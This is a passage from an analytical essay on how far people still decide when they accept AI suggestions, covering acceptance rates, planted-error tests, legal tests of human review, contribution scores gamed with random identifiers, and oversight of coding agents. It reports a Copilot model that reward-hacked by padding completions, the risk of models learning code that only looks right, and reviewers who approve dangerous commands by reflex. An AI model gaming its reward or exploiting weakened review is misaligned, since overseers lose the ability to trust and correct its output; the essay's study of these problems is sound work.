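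The measure is also crude. Clover timed how long students took to act after a suggestion appeared. The average was 12.2 seconds, far longer than anyone needs to read one line of code, so students must have spent part of that time thinking about something else. If a student rereads the assignment while a suggestion is on the screen, that time counts as viewing time even though she isn't looking at the suggestion.

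Very short viewing times are more useful for longer texts. The AI drafts that Chen and colleagues gave to oncologists averaged 169 words, which take roughly 40 seconds to read at about four words a second. A doctor who sends such a draft unchanged after five seconds hasn't read all of it. If she sends it after a minute, she may have read it or been interrupted. Viewing time can therefore show that a doctor didn't review a draft, and a hospital could use it to find the worst cases, but it can't show that a review would have caught an error.

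### What the law accepts as review

Lawmakers face the same problem, because some rules apply only if no person was properly involved. A 2024 California law, AB 3030, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. These messages must say that AI generated them and explain how to contact a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Messages "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" are exempt. The legislature clarified this exemption by amendment (Medical Board of California, 2024).

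Suppose a physician in California reads the draft that attributes a child's ketoacidosis to a stomach bug, finds it reasonable and sends it unchanged. The message qualifies for the exemption, so the parents need not be told that software wrote it. The exemption sets no standard for what the review must catch. UC San Diego's messages, by contrast, carried the notice even when a physician had reviewed and edited the draft.

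The exemption is defensible as a disclosure rule. Patients are still warned about messages that no professional has seen, and physicians have a reason to read what they send. A licensed physician also remains responsible for the advice, even if she wrote little of it. But responsibility is closer to formal authority than to real authority. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the physician decided the content of an exempt message, and Biro and colleagues' results suggest how often that mistake could matter.

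European law more readily allows scrutiny of whether the formal decision-maker actually made the decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that wants to avoid these restrictions has good reason to cite a human reviewer. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes an €825 million fine the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber for suspending drivers automatically. Uber has appealed the fine.

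In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice likewise looked past the bank's formal refusal of each loan to the credit score behind it. But the court's evidence was very close to an acceptance rate, and Ruth's record shows why such evidence is weak. Better evidence would be whether loan officers still refuse an applicant when the score is plainly wrong, for example because it mixes up two people with the same name. If they do, the score determines the outcome.

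The UK has since written the idea into its own law. A decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator's draft guidance from March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets this to mean that the person should review the decision while they can still affect it, and should have the ability, discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. This has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.

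These criteria don't include an approval rate. A companion page, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), recommends tracking how often reviewers change a decision after someone has challenged it. But the ICO treats frequent changes as a possible sign of faults in the system and doesn't use the figure to judge the reviewers.

The ICO's older guidance, to which the new draft still refers readers, is more direct about approval rates. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* describes analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output as a key part of monitoring. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers are "routinely agreeing" with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The second condition protects someone like Ruth. Her 92% would attract the regulator's attention, but she could then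 show the 8 errors she had stopped. The weakness is that Daniel's 40% might never prompt anyone to check whether he had genuinely assessed the outputs.

In its work on recruitment, the ICO judged human involvement by what reviewers did with individual cases. Most employers believed that their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. In one case study, the tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every candidate, but studied the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the rejections of red candidates were solely automated, even though the manager had clicked to reject them. An employer could test whether a manager would notice a wrong rating by giving a strong application a red one.

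A review process can meet most of the UK criteria and still fail such a test. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were professionally qualified, could change every draft, and saw each one before it went out, yet each error got past most of them. The criterion that matters is that reviewers actually assess the draft, and this is the hardest one to verify from a record.

These rules cover significant decisions about people, and few code completions or suggested email replies amount to one. The UK position is also still developing. As of November 2026, the ICO had yet to issue its statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Neither the UK criteria nor California's exemption requires anyone to measure what happens to a wrong suggestion.

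### The limits of planting errors

Planted-error tests work best on people who don't know about them, so Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell the students that some suggestions would be deliberately wrong. An ethics board approved the deception. This is acceptable for an hour in a classroom, but an employer who did it every week would probably lose the trust of its staff, and they would soon learn to expect the errors.

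Announcing the test in advance is more honest and may improve safety, since people who expect planted errors have a reason to look for them. But the result then describes people who know they are being tested. A hospital that ran announced tests for one month a year would learn little about how its staff handle wrong suggestions during the rest of the year.

A harder problem is that the researcher chooses the errors and can produce almost any miss rate by making them obvious or subtle. Nearly everyone will stop a reply that addresses the patient by the wrong name, but a dose that is slightly too high for a patient with a rare kidney condition will almost always get through. The result applies to real work only if the planted errors resemble the system's own. Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong lines don't fully reproduce the mistakes that language models make spontaneously.

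Errors in real drafts are often messier than planted ones. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that besides leaving out questions, the drafts in the Dartmouth research often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A test made up only of false statements would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are, because a missing question is much harder to notice. Missing questions are easy to plant by deleting them from a good draft. Another remedy is to build the test from real drafts in which other clinicians have found errors.

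In live care, a planted error can also hurt someone. Software could hold back any message that still contained the error, but the physician might already have phoned the patient with the wrong advice, and a patient with an urgent problem would wait longer for the right advice. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing AI inbox tools on a separate platform, away from live health records, to protect patients and keep the system stable. But physicians in such a test know nobody will be harmed, which is one of the doubts about Biro and colleagues' result. Tests in programming can be more realistic, because a company can plant a mistake in a proposed code change and automatically block the change before it reaches any customer.

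Hospitals can avoid both the deception and the danger by studying errors that occur naturally. Experts read a random sample of past drafts without seeing what the clinicians did with them, mark the ones that were wrong, and check how many of those errors reached the patient. The sample has to include rejected drafts, since leaving them out would remove many of the errors clinicians stopped. It also has to be large. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 7% of the drafts were unsafe to send unedited, and at that rate experts would have to read about 1,400 drafts to find 100 unsafe ones.

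## How much is decided in one acceptance

At the last count, the system had decided 11 of the programmer's 100 suggestions. Premise 5 counts a closing bracket as much as the function that calculates customers' bills. Counting them equally does no harm if the system's decisions are, on average, about as important as the programmer's. They may well be less important, because people probably look harder at code that matters and leave the small decisions to the system. But a long function is harder to check than a bracket, which makes people more likely to leave large decisions to the system too.

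One way to give choices different weights is to measure how much information each conveys.

### What a tap conveys

Information theory measures a choice by how many possibilities it rules out. Picking one of two equally likely options conveys one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Someone looking at three suggested replies has four options, counting "none of these", so her choice conveys at most 2 bits. If she ignores the suggestions 70% of the time and picks each of them 10% of the time, her choice conveys about 1.4 bits on average. Typing a ten-word reply would convey 30 bits even if she had only eight plausible choices for each word.

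By this measure, a person who taps "Sure, I'll be there." supplies only two bits of the message, and the system supplies the rest. That seems right for the wording, but those two bits include her decision to go to the meeting, which is the part people are most likely to remember.

Bits are also a poor guide to who is in control. Ruth, who accepted 92 of 100 suggestions and stopped all eight errors, conveyed about 0.4 bits per suggestion. Daniel, who accepted 40% of suggestions roughly at random, conveyed nearly 1 bit. His choices carried more information because they were harder to predict, even though he let the errors through. A patient who says yes or no to an operation conveys at most one bit but still decides whether it happens.

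### Scoring a text by how predictable it is

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole texts. It starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a piece of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each calculated from the words before it.

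The score compares the text's surprisal with and without the person's input, which is usually the prompt:

human contribution = 1 − (surprisal given the person's input / surprisal without it)

If an article has a surprisal of 100 nats without the prompt and 40 nats with it, the score is 0.6. The prompt accounts for 60% of the article's unpredictability, and the model fills in the other 40%.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 texts in each of four fields: news, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Language models polished each text or wrote a new one from its summary, its title or, except for poems, its subject in a few words. Scores generally fell in that order, from polished texts to those written from a subject. They also fell when a model wrote a longer text from the same title, as expected if the person supplies a fixed amount of information and the model supplies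 the rest. In real ChatGPT conversations, requests to edit a text generally scored higher than requests for creative writing. One editing request scored 93%, and one creative writing request scored 16%.

In 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, the text that human judges said had the higher human contribution also had the higher score. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the closest comparisons. They also told the judges to use the score's own definition of human contribution, which is the share of the output's information that came from the person. The high agreement therefore shows that the formula captures this definition well, but it does not show whether the definition covers what a teacher or an employer would want to know.

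Xie and colleagues also propose a version for texts whose prompt is unknown. It estimates the smallest contribution a person must have made by assuming that the missing prompt would have made the text about as predictable as a model's output normally is. That version agreed with the same judges in 92.87% of pairs. The researchers warn against equating informational contribution, in either version, with creativity or originality.

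### Random strings that count as human work

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found that a person can raise the score with meaningless text. They added a list of random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11" and "244.6 ms", to a prompt and asked the model to include them in the article word for word. A model has almost no chance of predicting "PX-7A9-A11" without the prompt but can copy it from the prompt, so nearly all of the string is scored as the person's contribution.

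The researchers used Xie and colleagues' 300 news articles and seven language models. These are the average scores for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the person supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete draft to polish | 0.85 |
| A title and eight random identifiers | 0.75 |
| A summary of the key ideas | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| A subject | 0.49 |
| A title and eight random identifiers, with the identifiers hidden from the evaluator | 0.23 |

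The two rows with identifiers cover all 300 articles and the others cover 30 of them, but the gaps are much too large for this to matter. Someone who supplies a title and some gibberish scores higher than someone who supplies the article's main ideas. The last row covers the same articles as the second, but the evaluator wasn't given the part of the prompt with the identifiers, so it treated them as very surprising text that the model had produced on its own.

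With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same articles were rated 85% human on average when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had only the visible request. A software company that stores full prompts and a teacher who sees only what the student typed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

To rule out other explanations, Amin and colleagues attached the identifiers to finished articles and scored each article with the right identifiers in the prompt, with none, and with wrong ones of the same form. Compared with no identifiers, the right ones raised the score in all 2,100 combinations of model and article, by an average of 32 to 51 points out of 100 depending on the model. Wrong identifiers produced only part of this gain, which means that much of it came from exact copying. The version that needs no prompt failed too. Adding the identifiers raised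 its estimate from 0.36 to 0.68, because it counts unpredictable text as evidence of a human author.

This happens because the score is an average over the parts of the text, weighted by each part's share of the total surprisal. In the researchers' example, an article with 400 nats of surprisal scores 0.40. Someone then adds identifiers with 100 nats of surprisal, which score 0.95 because the prompt predicts them almost perfectly. The overall score becomes 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51. The identifiers take up little space but account for a fifth of the surprisal, and their meaning doesn't affect the calculation.

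For the same reason, weighting words by their information doesn't fix edit rates. Suppose a model gives the dizzy patient's usual 10 mg a probability of 90% and 5 mg a probability of 10%. The doctor who halves the dose adds a word that carries 2.3 nats. The doctor who rewords the greetings changes 16 words. Fluent machine-written prose carries roughly one nat per word or part of a word, and even at that rate her changes total 16 nats, about seven times as much as the new dose.

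One objection is that the person did supply the information in the identifiers, and that in a laboratory protocol an identifier might be the essential information. Amin and colleagues accept this, which is why they tested news articles, where random codes add nothing. The attack is also conspicuous, and a subtler version that required just two ordinary words raised the score by only about 3 points. Honest users are therefore unlikely to produce such large errors by accident in casual writing. Clinical drafts are a harder case because they are full of drug names, doses and dates that software copies from the patient's record.

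### One transcript, two histories

A better formula might ignore gibberish. Amin and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that uses only the transcript (the recorded prompt and the final text).

Two students could hand in the same prompt and the same essay after doing different amounts of the work. Anna might work out the argument herself, type it into the prompt and ask a model to polish it, while Ben asks another model for an argument and pastes the answer into the prompt. Because their transcripts are identical, any method must give both students the same score. If Anna's true contribution is 80% and Ben's is zero, a score of either 80% or zero is right for one student and wrong by 80 points for the other. A score of 40% keeps the larger error as small as possible, at 40 points for each student, because moving the score towards one student's true contribution moves it away from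 the other's.

The worst-case error is therefore at least half the contribution at stake. A more powerful language model doesn't remove this limit, because it can only improve the estimate of which history is more common, not establish which one happened. The possible error also grows with the apparent contribution, so a transcript is least reliable as proof when the person appears to have contributed the most.

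This result is about the worst case. In a class where nearly everybody writes their own prompts, a score could be right about most students. A teacher could use it to estimate the class average, but can't use it to certify any particular essay.

The problem also arises when nobody is cheating. If a score were based on everything that Stanford's drafting system received, a draft could count as mostly human even though the doctor answering the message had contributed nothing. The human contribution would have come from the patient and whoever wrote the last clinic note.

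A record of how the text came about would help. Amin and colleagues suggest authenticated logs of exchanges between people and models, revision histories, and content credentials, which are tamper-resistant labels attached to a file. A revision history showing that Anna built up her argument over two hours, before any model was involved, would show that her text did not come about the way Ben's did. In the hospital, the record could show that the doctor had written "stay on 10 mg" in last month's clinic note. The draft's instruction would then repeat her own earlier decision, and accepting it would transfer very little decision authority.

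Process records also have limits. Ben could retype his borrowed argument slowly, with a few false starts, and even NIRVANA's keystroke logs couldn't show where an idea came from. But each reliable record rules out some of the possible histories that a transcript leaves open, which better scoring can't do.

### Weighing decisions by what depends on them

The alternative to counting information is to weight each decision by how much depends on it. If the billing function matters as much as the programmer's other 99 decisions combined, it has half the total weight. The system's 11 decisions then carry about 55% of the weight if they include the billing function, and about 6% if they don't. An unweighted count gives 11% in both cases.

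Reasonable people will choose these weights differently. One person might weigh a decision by how much money it affects and another by how hard it would be to reverse. That is a weakness, but equal weights are also a choice, and a bad one in this example. An evaluator who is unsure can try several sets of weights and report the range of results.

For software, it helps to separate decisions by level. Here is a program that charges customers for paying late:

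| Level | What someone has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the program is for | Make late payers cover the cost of the delay |
| Design | Which approach to take | Charge daily interest rather than a fixed fee |
| Implementation | How each part works | Count the days since the due date, then round to the nearest cent |
| Line | The exact code | Write `days_late > 0` rather than `days_late >= 0` |

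A decision at one level usually narrows the options below it without settling them. A programmer who asks for daily interest has ruled out a fixed fee but hasn't said how to round the result. When she accepts a single completed line, the system decides only at the bottom level. If she asks an agent to "add late fees" and merges the code, that one acceptance may cover every decision except the goal.

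The levels are only a rough guide to importance. The example in the last row decides whether customers who pay on the due date are charged as if they were late. A company might care much more about that than about which database it uses.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure who decides at each level. The researchers had a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Anthropic's language model, Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

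On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning roughly corresponds to goal and design in the table, and execution to implementation and line. Claude therefore made about 80% of the choices about how to write the software and about 30% of the choices about what to write.

Anthropic was right to report the two shares separately, because a combined figure would depend on how finely the model divides up the work. If the model lists 10 planning and 90 execution decisions in a session, the user's combined share is 25%. If it lists 50 of each, the share is 45%. All decisions within each category still count equally, though, so the separate shares also rely on premise 5, on a smaller scale.

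The method also uses only transcripts, so if a user pastes in a plan that another AI wrote, the model will probably attribute the plan to the user. Checking the attributions by hand is difficult because sessions are long, and Anthropic says only that they agreed with a stronger model's in "the majority of sessions". The 70% and 20% are best treated as rough estimates. They also leave out non-interactive use, where software starts Claude Code and no person makes decisions along the way.

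The number of actions Claude takes per prompt is a poor measure of how much it decides, because a long stretch of independent work can follow from very good instructions or from almost none. Claude averaged about 12 actions per prompt for expert users and 5 for novices, perhaps because an expert's instructions are precise enough to keep it going for longer. But it took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

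### Three figures from Google and Anthropic

In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, announced in April that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous autumn and, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), 25% in 2024. Pichai doesn't say whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how it treats a suggestion that an engineer rewrote. He does say that engineers approved all of this code. The 75% is therefore a share of output, and it includes both code that engineers studied and code they approved without studying.

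Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar figure with a better definition. It reports that in May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production. The company calls this conservative because its attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included.

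The result depends on what is counted. In January, Fortune (2026) reported 70% to 90% for the whole company, about 90% for Claude Code's own code, and 100% for one engineer, Boris Cherny.

A count of lines also doesn't show that engineers gave anything up. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still wrote 100 and Claude added 700, Claude's share would be 87.5%, but she would have handed over none of her former work. In reality, many engineers have probably stopped typing most of their code, and one told colleagues that they hadn't written any for about five months. But some of the new code does jobs that people would otherwise have left undone, such as a batch of over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

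Anthropic's other figure is closer to decision authority because it rates who carried the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The rating uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human does. Anthropic applied it to records such as Slack messages. The scale's upper levels fit the levels of a software task fairly well, though the last three columns here are an interpretation and not part of Epoch AI's definitions:

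| Rating | What the AI does | Goal | Design | Implementation and lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | Person | Mostly person | Mostly AI |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a human supervising | Person | Mostly AI | AI |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution | AI | AI | AI |

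More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none of the measured areas had reached AL5, so close to two thirds was at AL3. The 80% and the 26% are therefore compatible. They come from different months and cover different work, but together they suggest that Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic while people still closely direct most of the research and development. Reading the 80% as Claude's share of the decisions would considerably overstate its authority.

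The figures also seem to have moved at different speeds. The share of code was already between 70% and 90% in January and was over 80% in May, so it may hardly have changed. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter between February and August. Share of output has a serious limitation as a measure, because once a system writes nearly all the lines, its share can't rise much further, even while it takes over more design decisions.

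All three figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the tools. Pichai gave his figure to an audience of cloud customers as an example of Google using its own products. Anthropic is more open about the weaknesses of its data, and says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics. Until they do, the direction of these trends is more believable than the exact percentages.

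### Whether small choices add up

Implementation choices may seem too minor to count as authority, whoever makes them. A manager who lets a print shop choose the paper hasn't lost control of the report. If a person sets the goal and the design and doesn't mind how the rest turns out, she loses nothing by leaving it to the system.

Small choices can settle a large question that nobody has asked yet. For example, a programmer might ask an agent for a monthly report on late payments. The agent writes code that stores the month of each payment and discards the exact day, which is adequate for the report. If the company decides a year later to charge daily interest on those old debts, it can't, because the dates are gone. The agent's choice about one database column removed one of the company's options for how to treat its customers.

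Small choices can also accumulate. Say an agent makes 1,000 choices while building a web page, and each makes the page a millisecond faster or slower. If the effects are random, they mostly cancel out, and the page typically ends up about 32 milliseconds faster or slower. If every choice slows the page, it ends up a second slower. A single model's choices are more likely to lean in one direction than those of 1,000 different programmers, because the model has the same habits every time, while many of the programmers' habits cancel out.

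Anthropic argues that great new ideas in research are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It describes daily research as largely a chain of decisions about what to try next. If that is right, a system that makes most of those decisions strongly influences where the research goes, even if a person chose the problem.

Anthropic's evidence that Claude could choose a researcher's next step well is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour and asked Claude to suggest the next step instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model in April 2026 to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only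 about 20% of the time. The test measures the quality of Claude's advice, not how often researchers leave the choice to it.

A person who sets the goal keeps strong control if she can test the result against it. In another Anthropic project, Claude-powered agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Those rules determined which of the agents' small choices counted as progress. Similarly, someone who times the web page will notice the extra second without reading any of the 1,000 choices behind it, and can tell the agent to fix it.

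This works only for things somebody thinks to test. The programmer's report on late payments would have passed every test she wrote, because nobody needed the dates at the time. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to read the code and ask what the company might want later. That kind of review is becoming scarcer relative to the amount of code, at least at Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck.

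## What a rising acceptance rate shows

If a company's acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30% in a year, the suggestions may have improved, or people may have stopped checking them. Different people may also be using the software, or it may be filtering out more suggestions before showing them.

### Four ways to get from 20% to 30%

The formula *A* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s* helps separate these causes. As before, *c* is the match rate and *s* is the chance that a person accepts a suggestion that differs from their own plan. Suppose 15% of suggestions match people's plans at first, and people accept all of those and 6% of the rest.

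| What changed | *c* | *s* | Acceptance rate | Displacements per 100 suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 15% | 6% | 20% | 5 |
| Suggestions match people's plans better | 26% | 6% | 30% | 4 |
| People accept more suggestions that differ | 15% | 18% | 30% | 15 |
| A filter hides 33 of every 100 suggestions, all of which people would have ignored | 22% | 10% | 30% | 8 |

With better matching, the software saves more typing, and displacement falls slightly because fewer suggestions differ from what the person had in mind. If the match rate stays at 15% and people become more willing to accept different suggestions, displacement triples, even though the acceptance rate is 30% in both cases.

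A higher *s* doesn't necessarily mean that people are deferring to the AI. Someone who reads every suggestion will accept more of the unfamiliar ones if those suggestions become better than her own ideas. Planting errors in the suggestions would distinguish her from a colleague who has stopped reading them.

The filter raises both *c* and *s*, although nobody has changed how they treat any suggestion. Displacements rise from 5 to 8 per 100 suggestions shown only because the software shows fewer suggestions, and the number per hour of work does not change.

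A change in the mix of users can have the same effect. If one group accepts 10% of suggestions, another accepts 50%, and the second group's share of the suggestions grows from a quarter to a half, the overall rate rises from 20% to 30% even though each group's own rate stays the same.

A company can estimate *c* and work out *s* at the start and end of the year by hiding a few suggestions at random each time. It should follow the same users throughout and keep the display rules fixed. Without these steps, a ten-point rise in the acceptance rate could reflect anything from a small fall in displacement to a tripling.

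### When nurses joined the physicians

A trial at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, shows how easily the causes get mixed up. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed 27 physicians who received GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients. At the end of August 2023, the hospital system replaced its original instructions to the model with ones the researchers had tested against expert-written answers. In December, 17 nurses joined, and staff received more training.

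| Period | Users | Drafts generated | Drafts used | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August 2023, original instructions | 27 physicians | 3,882 | 778 | 20.0% |
| August to December 2023, improved instructions | The same 27 physicians | 3,723 | 549 | 14.7% |
| December 2023 to February 2024, more training | 27 physicians and 17 nurses | 2,573 | 920 | 35.8% |

The paper's main comparison is between 17.5%, the rate for the first two periods together, and 35.8%. But the physicians used fewer drafts after the instructions improved, even though the share they marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. The overall increase therefore doesn't by itself show that clinicians had come to trust the drafts or that the new instructions had worked. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the physicians had already formed an opinion of the drafts and didn't revise it when the drafts got better.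 Another possibility is that physicians who had lost interest stopped rating them.

The nurses probably explain much of the later jump, though they may not explain all of it. In a trial by English and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues review, nurses were more likely than physicians or medical assistants to recommend such a tool. The system generated about 35 drafts a day before the nurses joined and about 42 afterwards. If the physicians kept receiving 35 a day, the nurses received only a sixth of the drafts, and even if they used every one, the physicians' own rate must have risen to about 24%. If the nurses instead took over many of the physicians' messages, the physicians' rate may not have risen at all. The published totals don't separate the two groups, so it's unclear which happened.

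The paper also reports that clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This figure covers all 7,605 drafts from the two periods before the nurses joined, including unused ones. Of the 1,327 drafts the physicians did use, 15% were sent identical or nearly identical, another 38% led to messages at least two thirds similar to the draft, and 47% led to substantially different messages. Counting only the first two groups lowers the physicians' rate from 17.5% to about 9%. The paper has no editing figures for the period with the nurses, so it's unclear whether the system's share of the wording doubled along with the rate.

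Better drafts can raise acceptance. Hu and colleagues describe a trial by Yan and colleagues in which physicians accepted significantly more drafts after several rounds of improvements to the instructions. The rise from 12% to 20% at NYU Langone may have a similar cause. But the Wisconsin physicians' reaction is a good reason not to infer from a rise or fall in the rate that the drafts got better or worse.

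### Training a model to be accepted

A company can also make acceptance the goal. GitHub says it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. This is consistent with the formula, because the surest way to get a suggestion accepted is to propose what the programmer was about to type, and the end of a line is much easier to guess than a whole function. A model trained this way has a high *c* and displaces very little of what the programmer would have written, so its acceptance rate can rise while its influence on the code shrinks.

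GitHub now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", meaning characters that the programmer accepts and leaves in the code. The two targets can favour different models:

| | Short suggestions | Long suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Characters in each | 10 | 80 |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Share of accepted characters retained | 100% | 75% |
| Retained characters | 400 | 1,500 |

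The short suggestions score higher on acceptance rate, while the long ones score much higher on retained characters. The number of retained characters, the newer target, is a better measure of how much the system contributes to the finished code, because it counts only text that the programmer keeps and gives more weight to a function than to half a line. It still doesn't measure displacement, since a programmer may retain 1,500 characters that she would have typed herself.

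The retained-characters target has its own weakness too. GitHub trained its newer model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good completions and training makes similar ones more likely. An early version learned to write completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, the notes in a program that have no effect when it runs. GitHub calls this "reward hacking" and added a penalty for it. GitHub doesn't say that the retained-characters target caused the problem, but such padding could do well on that target because a programmer can safely leave a useless comment in place.

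The more worrying possibility is that the model learns to write code that only looks right. If programmers accept code that resembles good code without testing it, training on their acceptances rewards the resemblance. Acceptance would then rise through *s*, and the training signal would come from people who had stopped checking. GitHub's account contains no evidence that this happened, and the company's safeguards make it less likely. GitHub runs the model's suggestions against real tests, has another language model score them, and releases a new version only if several measures improve in live use. A customer who sees only the 12% rise in acceptance can't tell how well those safeguards worked.

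### Attention per approval

People who use coding agents approve commands and whole sets of changes, and the number of approvals can grow much faster than the time available for them. A reviewer who spends ten hours a month on 20 pull requests has 30 minutes for each. If she has to review 40 in the same ten hours, she has 15 minutes for each. Her approval rate may stay the same, so it helps to look at how much attention each approval gets as well as the rate.

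Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

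Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users give less attention to each action they approve, but not necessarily less to the result. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which sounds like supervision. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and users could have made some of those without reading the code.

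Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for its findings. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more intervention. The product also asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people finding the setting. The study also can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss most of the serious mistakes.

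A later experiment tested this for individual approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

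Where dangerous commands are rare, an approval log would barely show that decline. In ordinary use, the approval rate was already 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more informative. People apparently still judge the design of the work, where there is more to disagree about, even while they routinely approve the commands that carry it out.

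The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have used an automated check by default in place of most manual approvals. In the experiment, that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The new default will greatly increase the share of actions that no person approves, even if no user becomes more trusting. Comparisons between the February figures and later ones will have to account for this change.

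The best evidence on whole pull requests comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

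| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The merge rate, which is the acceptance rate for pull requests, fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. A manager who watched only these figures would have seen twice the output at the same standard and would have had no reason to think that review had changed.

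Yet the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Twice as many pull requests of the larger size would leave the reviewer with ten hours a month less than a third as much time for each line. Reviewers probably didn't read twice as many pull requests as closely as before, although a reviewer may approve a change without comment after studying it and finding nothing to say.

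Some evidence, however, suggests that reviewers were not approving AI code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers had less attention to give each pull request because there was so much more to review, and the company responded by letting a growing share of the code skip human review.

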